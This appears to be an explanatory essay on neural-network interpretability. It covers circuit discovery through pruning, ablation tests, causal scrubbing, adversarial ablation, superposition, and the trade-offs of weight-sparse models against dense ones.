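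A neuron that is off sends nothing forward, so it can't have carried the signal for that photograph. Pruning can turn it on, though, just as deleting one negative connection turned on h₂ in the first small network. To show how bad this can get, Khakzar and colleagues deliberately designed a poor pruning method, which repeatedly deletes the least important neuron among those that are on and keeps those that are off. When 10 per cent of the neurons remained, about 69 per cent of them had originally been off.

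They also tested an existing method that gives each neuron an adjustable gate and puts an L1 penalty on the gates rather than the weights. When every gate started at 1, about 8 per cent of the selected neurons had originally been off. When the gates started at random values, the paths matched the neurons the full network had used less closely. The penalty and the network were the same, so the difference came from the gates' starting values.

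Khakzar and colleagues instead rank neurons by their contribution in the full network, which they estimate by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A neuron that is off scores zero and can't be selected. To study the selected path, they hold all the other neurons at their original values, so nothing new turns on. In one test, they generated images that produced the strongest response through 2 per cent of the neurons. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while those chosen by pruning produced something like noise unless the gates had started at 1.

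Ranking neurons by contribution ensures that the selected ones were active, but not that they mattered to the output. Two neurons can both score highly even if their effects cancel, as can also happen with flow scores.

### Too many circuits that work

Searching more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem, because many different answers may look correct. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in their exclusive-or network and found 85 that worked. For each one, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

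They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that represented its intermediate results. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the neurons' values with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. This is a stricter test because it intervenes in the full network. They found perfect matches for both formulas they tried, and 159 matches in all.

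The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. In networks trained on single logic gates, widening both hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

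These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, and a task with only four possible inputs allows many different labels. Still, choosing the sparsest circuit did not settle which one the network used. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

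They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably lets them do so may be good enough. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who works on methods for splitting networks into mechanisms, told Filan that he hasn't decided whether a network has one true decomposition or only a shortest and simplest description. But even on the second view, a description is bad if it fails when someone intervenes in the network.

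### How cancelling parts produce a false circuit

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still be false. Suppose a model has three nodes and predicts "she" when their sum is positive and "he" when it is negative. After a female name, node a contributes 2, node b contributes 3 and node c contributes −3. After a male name, each contribution has the opposite sign. Nodes b and c always cancel, so the answer comes from a.

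| Nodes left on | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c (full model) | 2 | −2 |
| a | 2 | −2 |
| b | 3 | −3 |
| a and c | −1 | 1 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 |

If pruning keeps only one node, that node will be b, because b alone gives the most confident right answers. This circuit is sufficient, and it also appears to be necessary, since ablating b in the full model leaves a and c, which together give the wrong answer every time. Mean ablation gives the same results as zero ablation if male and female names are equally common, because each node's average is then zero. Node b therefore passes both tests, even though c cancels its entire effect.

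Testing more combinations exposes the mistake. If b alone explained the answer, the model would give that answer whichever other nodes were on. But when b and c are on and a is off, the total is 0, which favors neither answer. Node a alone also fails the test, because a and c together give the wrong answer. The smallest set that passes is a and b, which gives the right answer whether c is on or off. The set needs b even though c cancels it, because without b, c would outweigh a.

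This kind of cancellation is less likely in a network trained with an L1 penalty.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues discuss how far their tests can be trusted, using causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, as the standard of comparison. Causal scrubbing requires that if two values of a node have the same meaning according to an explanation, swapping one for the other must not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its activation with its value from any other text must not affect performance either.

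If a neuron in the string-closing circuit indicates only whether the opening quote was single or double, its value from one double-quoted string should work equally well in another. Replacing the value of a neuron outside the circuit with its value from unrelated code should not affect how the network closes the string.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. The circuits meet the first condition on some tasks but not others. In early experiments, the second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which can disturb a circuit very little. For example, if an outside node is 4 on half of all texts and −4 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 0, a value it never takes. Resampling sets it to 4 or −4, which may overturn a circuit's preference for the right answer if that preference is only 3.

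They defend mean ablation on two grounds. First, unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on nodes outside it, and then they should hurt performance much more often than they help. Second, if mean ablation removed something the model needs, the necessity test should show that the model doesn't rely on the circuit. They also found mean ablation more demanding than one popular alternative, swapping in activations from a paired prompt with the other answer. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so that method misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

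The first argument is reasonable for a random ablation, but a learned mask is not random, because the search keeps the rare combinations that help. The necessity test is more useful, and it rules out circuits made of nodes the model never relies on. But node b passed it in the example above, and a node can be necessary without doing what its label describes.

In another test, Drori ranked a model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits did badly. But the missing nodes were often active on most tokens, and their activations had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they act like constants, keeping later layers within their normal range, so a circuit may be able to leave them out without misdescribing the calculation.

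### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, proposed testing a circuit against many partial ablations instead of ablating everything outside it at once. Each test would ablate a random subset of the outside nodes, or an adversary would choose the subset that does the most damage. Random choices can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails for only one combination of 20 outside nodes, a random test has about a one in a million chance of finding it.

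Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tried this on a small dense language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and learned how important each piece is for each token. The model uses about 10,000 of these pieces. An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used random ablations. The new version adds an adversary that can set each unimportant piece to any strength between zero and full, using gradient steps to find the most damaging combination.

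Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction, first without random or adversarial ablation and then with both. The table gives the probability of "her" when they treated the remaining pieces in different ways.

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Others weakened at random | Others set by an adversary |
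|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry information about the princess's gender to the next token, and others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also work for "The lady lost". They are nearly the same pieces that have the strongest influence in the larger set, so this explanation is correct but incomplete. It leaves out everything that stops the model from predicting some other word. The small circuit is also more confident than the full model, which is a warning sign. Pruning with random ablation alone was not much better. It gave 14 pieces, and the adversary again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

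A second example compares a circuit with the full model. After "< u , v", the full model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output pieces of one attention layer cuts this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces. When they switched off everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1, as though that layer didn't matter. When an adversary controlled the outside pieces instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects a large share of published circuits, because most methods use no adversary.

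But an adversary with too much freedom will make true explanations fail the test as well. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add 0.01 to the right answer's lead or subtract 0.01 from it, and their effects cancel out on a given prompt. Removing a random half of them typically changes the lead by about 0.16. Removing only the 500 that help lowers it by 5, which could overturn almost any answer.

One remedy is to make the adversary choose a single combination for a whole batch of prompts. A node that happens to help on one prompt will hurt on another, so small random effects no longer line up. Bushnaq and colleagues use this restriction when they test their decomposition, but the decomposition still fails when the adversary searches for longer. The error, which is zero when the outputs match the original model's, rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40 after 320. They don't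 have a satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that a researcher might realistically want to make.

### Checks for a small network trained with L1

A small network trained with an L1 penalty is easier to check than a language model. The diagram that connectivity pruning produces can't leave out a path the network used. The trouble starts when someone reduces the diagram further with a threshold, a flow score or a learned mask, or trains the network again. These checks apply to any such reduction:

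1. Keep a copy of the network from before the reduction, and don't retrain before comparing the two. Test both on new inputs, including some that the original gets wrong. The reduced network should make the same mistakes. If it is noticeably more accurate or more confident, the diagram probably lacks something that the original uses.
2. Record the activation of every remaining neuron in both networks. Flag any neuron that is on in the reduced network for inputs where it was off in the original. Base each neuron's label on its behaviour in the original.
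3. Ablate the claimed paths in the original network, then ablate random sets with the same number of weights in each layer. Try both zero and mean ablation, and report both.
4. Replace the activations of neurons outside the diagram with their values on other, randomly chosen inputs.
5. Switch the outside neurons on and off in different combinations. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 combinations, so it is possible to test them all. With more neurons, sample a few thousand combinations, then search for the one that does the most damage across a whole batch of inputs.
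6. List other rules that would fit the training data, and test inputs on which they disagree. If x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together in the data, include cases where only one of them is high.
7. Apply the same reduction to a nonsense task and to a network with random weights. A diagram with 30 connections is weak evidence if nonsense needs only 35.
8. Repeat the reduction several times on one trained network, with different starting masks if it uses them. Then repeat the training from different starting weights. Variation in the first case comes from the search, while variation in the second can also come from the network having learned a different solution.
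9. Use the diagram to predict a mistake that nobody has yet seen the original network make. Write the prediction down, then test it.

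## What happens as networks grow

The most thorough checks on a small network depend on listing every possibility, such as all its paths or all the combinations of a dozen neurons. This soon becomes impossible as networks grow. A computer can go through the digit classifier's eight million paths quickly, but in a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, 10³⁰ paths join a single input to a single output. Listing them at a billion paths a second would take about 30 trillion years.

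### Adding up paths without listing them

Flow scores still work at this size, because summing all 10³⁰ flows takes about nine million multiplications, roughly one for each weight between the hidden layers.

Finding the strongest path takes no more work. A program goes forward one layer at a time and keeps only the largest flow into each neuron. Suppose the largest flows into two neurons are 3 and 0.5, and their weights to the next neuron are 0.2 and 2. Multiplying each flow by its weight gives 0.6 and 1, so the program keeps the second. At the output, it traces its choices back to the input to recover the path. But that path may explain almost nothing, because it is only one of 10³⁰.

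Pruning makes a network's paths readable only if it removes enough weights for the network's depth. Each path in this network has 11 weights. If every weight had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, about 100 million paths would still join each input to each output. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number would be 0.001, so most pairs would have no path. Real pruning is not random, and in a transformer a signal can skip a layer, because each layer adds to the channels without replacing what they carry. Still, a deep network can be 99 per cent sparse and have far too many paths to read.

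### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition gives a network a reason to keep connections that a reader would like to remove. Suppose a network has to pass on whether a token is a number, a name or a verb, and only two neurons are available. It can still represent all three:

n₁ = ReLU(number + verb)

n₂ = ReLU(name + verb)

The next layer can recover the concepts from these two values:

number = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

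name = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

verb = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a verb, both neurons are 1, and the next layer correctly computes 0, 0 and 1. The arrangement fails when a token is both a number and a name, because both neurons are then 1 and the next layer computes 0, 0 and 1 again, as if the token were a verb. If such tokens are rare, the mistake hardly affects the loss.

This network has ten nonzero weights, all 1 or −1, so its L1 penalty is 10λ. A simpler network would give numbers and names one neuron each and ignore verbs, for a penalty of 4λ. If ignoring verbs adds less than 6λ to the loss, the simpler network has a lower total of loss and penalty, and the penalty has reduced accuracy. If it adds more, the concepts stay spread across the two neurons. A third neuron would avoid this tradeoff, because three separate neurons need only six weights and make no mistakes.

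The smeared network's diagram is also misleading. Two paths lead from "verb" to the output for "number", one contributing 1 and the other −1. They only cancel each other, but connectivity pruning keeps both.

In a language model, such leftovers may not cancel exactly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference weights, which connect interpretable parts of a model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Two concepts that never occur together can have a large weight between them, which looks like a path the model uses. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens because the features they joined were never active together. In a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement. Turner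 and colleagues hope that removing interference weights would reveal a sparse model inside the dense one. Sparsity could then be recovered after training, but nobody has yet done this for a large model.

### The measured trade-off

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights in weight-sparse models from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and separately varied the models' width. At a fixed width, removing weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

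The third neuron in the example above suggests why. A wider model has more room to keep concepts apart, and spreading the same number of weights over more neurons leaves fewer on each. A wider model also has more possible positions for each weight, so the pattern of connections can itself hold more information.

These curves come from small models trained with a hard limit on nonzero weights, and nobody has shown that an L1 or group penalty would give the same curves. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. This reflects their method's progress so far and isn't evidence that larger interpretable models are impossible. They would like to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

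*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a somewhat larger sparse model, a version of GPT-2 small with 26.8 million nonzero weights, as a baseline for a different method. On two of the four tasks, ablating the model's circuit barely harmed its answers or even improved them, so those circuits failed the test of necessity. Size may not be the reason, because the model also differed in other ways from those of Gao and colleagues. Only about 68 per cent of its weights were zero, against 99.9 per cent in their sparsest models. Its activations were not sparse, and it was trained on general web text instead of code. The result shows that weight sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a usable circuit.

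Explanations also get larger as tasks get harder, from 41 edges around the string-closing circuit to 283 around the main channels for counting brackets. If one person took a day to read 41 edges, they would need about 22,000 days to read the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the sparsest model. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which only automated tools could interpret. They also accept that some behaviours may have no simple description, but they have not measured either limit.

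The researchers also don't know why concepts remain partly spread across channels in their more complex circuits. A little superposition may always be worth having, or the models may be too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of channels, whereas the sparse autoencoders used to separate concepts can have millions of units.

### Why zeros save so little time

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with comparable ability, for both training and use. A model with only one nonzero weight in 1,000 should need far less arithmetic, but the hardware can't take much advantage of the zeros.

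Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. At that level of sparsity, a block of 128 by 256 weights would have about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768, but the chip fetches and multiplies the zeros too. A program could send only the nonzero weights to the chip's general-purpose circuits, but on Nvidia's H100 those circuits perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the circuits that multiply blocks. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose circuits were faster only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero.

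Regular patterns of zeros suit the hardware better. Some chips can skip work if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which at most doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues got a smaller speedup in practice, and a pattern imposed on groups of four weights does not show which connections a task needs.

Sparse weights can speed up only two of the three large multiplications that training requires for each layer: computing the outputs and passing the error back. The third, which finds how each weight should change, multiplies two dense tables, and the method needs the full result because a deleted weight may have to be restored. If all three take equally long, the multiplications would be only three times faster overall even if the sparse ones took no time.

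Gao and colleagues think better algorithms could reduce much of this waste, but they are more pessimistic about hardware. Even a chip designed for irregular zeros would need wiring that can send any number to any place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models. This is an engineering argument rather than a measurement, but it doesn't depend on the details of their training method.

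Irregular zeros can still save some time. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes new GPU programs that use zeros produced by a mild L1 penalty to run models with billions of weights up to 20.5 per cent faster and train them up to 21.9 per cent faster. The savings depend on the input text, which suggests that the zeros are in the activations instead of the weights. The method therefore doesn't give a large network a fixed, sparse set of connections.

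Sparse activations seem to cost less accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different numbers of neurons and different limits on how many could be active. Their results roughly follow this formula:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per channel, and K is the number active for each token in each layer. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Some of the width was wasted in very wide layers with few active neurons: at M = 64 and K = 8, 23 per cent of the neurons were effectively dead. Applying the formula to large models is a guess.

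### Bridges from a dense model to a sparse one

If large sparse models take too much compute, a smaller one might still help explain a dense model. Gao and colleagues built bridges for this purpose, placing one before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer.

Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges have to do three things:

1. Translate each model's activations accurately into the other's.
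2. Give the dense model's predictions when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over.
3. Give the same predictions when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer model has eight places to choose between the two, so 256 mixtures are possible. Gao and colleagues trained only on mixtures that switch between sparse and dense once.

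The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In the first test, the channel encoded the type of quotation mark. The researchers took text with a double-quoted string and moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, the channel distinguished lines of code that should end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines that should not, such as "return True". Changing it made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

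Both models therefore hold matching information at corresponding places, and the dense model uses it. The tests don't show that the information follows the same path in both. Two models can match closely and still be wired differently, as with Korznikov and colleagues' dense copy of a sparse layer. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to choose which parts of the dense model to ablate and to predict the damage.

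Gao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation was about as strong as the one between two dense models trained from different starting weights. This is encouraging, but some tokens are hard to predict by any method, which could explain part of the correlation.

Bridges still require sparse training, and training a sparse model to follow a large dense one on all text would take a great deal of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or the refusal of requests. Even if a narrow bridge worked, it wouldn't show whether the dense model uses other paths for other behaviours.

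### Sparse factors of existing weights

Yan and colleagues avoid training a second model. They take a weight matrix W from a dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit between the matrix's inputs and outputs. The unit reads the few inputs with nonzero entries in A, adds them up, and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in B. A unit that reads 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs has 20 edges and can replace 100 separate weights if those weights follow the right pattern.

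The method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, fixes the total number of nonzero entries in advance, without an L1 or group penalty. It alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed, keeping only as many entries as the limit allows at each step. Most runs use a small sample of text to make the product of A and B most accurate for activations the model actually produces. A version that uses no text came closer to the original weights but predicted text less well at high sparsity.

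For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a good approximation, while methods that train a replacement needed about a million. At matched accuracy, the resulting circuits also had fewer edges than those from the other methods. However, the factors were less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models. In this comparison, the two factors together had more than a million nonzero entries, half as many as the original matrix.

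Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small at once. The small errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the values of the nonzero entries while keeping their positions fixed reduced it to 3.44, slightly better than the 3.45 of their sparse model trained from scratch. The process used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of what the sparse model needed. That comparison leaves out the text GPT-2 had already been trained on, but someone who already has a dense model would not need to repeat that training.

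The largest test used Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The method again found circuits with fewer edges than the alternatives, but it replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model dense. The test doesn't show that the method can trace a path from input to output in a model of that size.

If the method holds up, researchers could get a sparse description of a model's weights without sparse training. But it leaves the original neurons in place between the matrices, so a neuron that mixes several concepts still mixes them. The factors also aren't unique, and Yan and colleagues warn that the units can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the chosen sparsity. They measured each circuit against the factored model, which approximates the original, so the circuits also need to be tested in the original.

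### Fewer links between tokens

Another way to simplify an existing model is to train it further. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, left the weights dense and reduced the number of links that attention makes between tokens. They put a gate on each possible link, applied an L0 penalty to open gates, and held the loss near a chosen target. When the loss falls below the target, the penalty grows stronger.

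Draye and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights. In GPT-2, 0.22 per cent of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. In OLMo, 0.44 per cent stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges, although the researchers reported whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit.

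This is good evidence that most attention links are dispensable in a model far larger than any weight-sparse one. It is weaker evidence about which paths the original model used, because further training may have rerouted the calculation. The same may have happened in the network with two entangled skills that Michaud and colleagues pruned.

### Are dense models already sparse?

Researchers may not need to make a model sparse to find small circuits in it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with eight billion weights, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier studies had often measured the output of a feed-forward layer, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing made the circuits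 about 100 times smaller.

With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The same neuron is counted separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller.

The connections were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80 per cent of the preference. So the model uses few neurons for this task, but there are too many paths between them to read as a diagram.

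In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the model's top answer. A person can follow this account, but it leaves out more than 90 per cent of the neurons the method found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

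Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the third neuron in the example above may matter less than how the layers are put together.

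In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the blocks chosen for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They did not ablate one block that is always on.

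inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this kind of sparsity holds as models grow. The study covered 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

| Family of dense models | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
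| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in every family, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose. These counts are much higher than the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit because they cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, rather than a single choice between verb forms. They may also be too high, since the strongest activations, which were the ones kept, are not necessarily the most useful.

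These results weaken the case for using sparse training to find which neurons matter to a narrow task, but they do much less to weaken the case for using it to find paths. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, which form about 41 billion pairs, over 400 times as many as in the smallest model. Many of those pairs may not interact, but dense training does not set their connections to zero.
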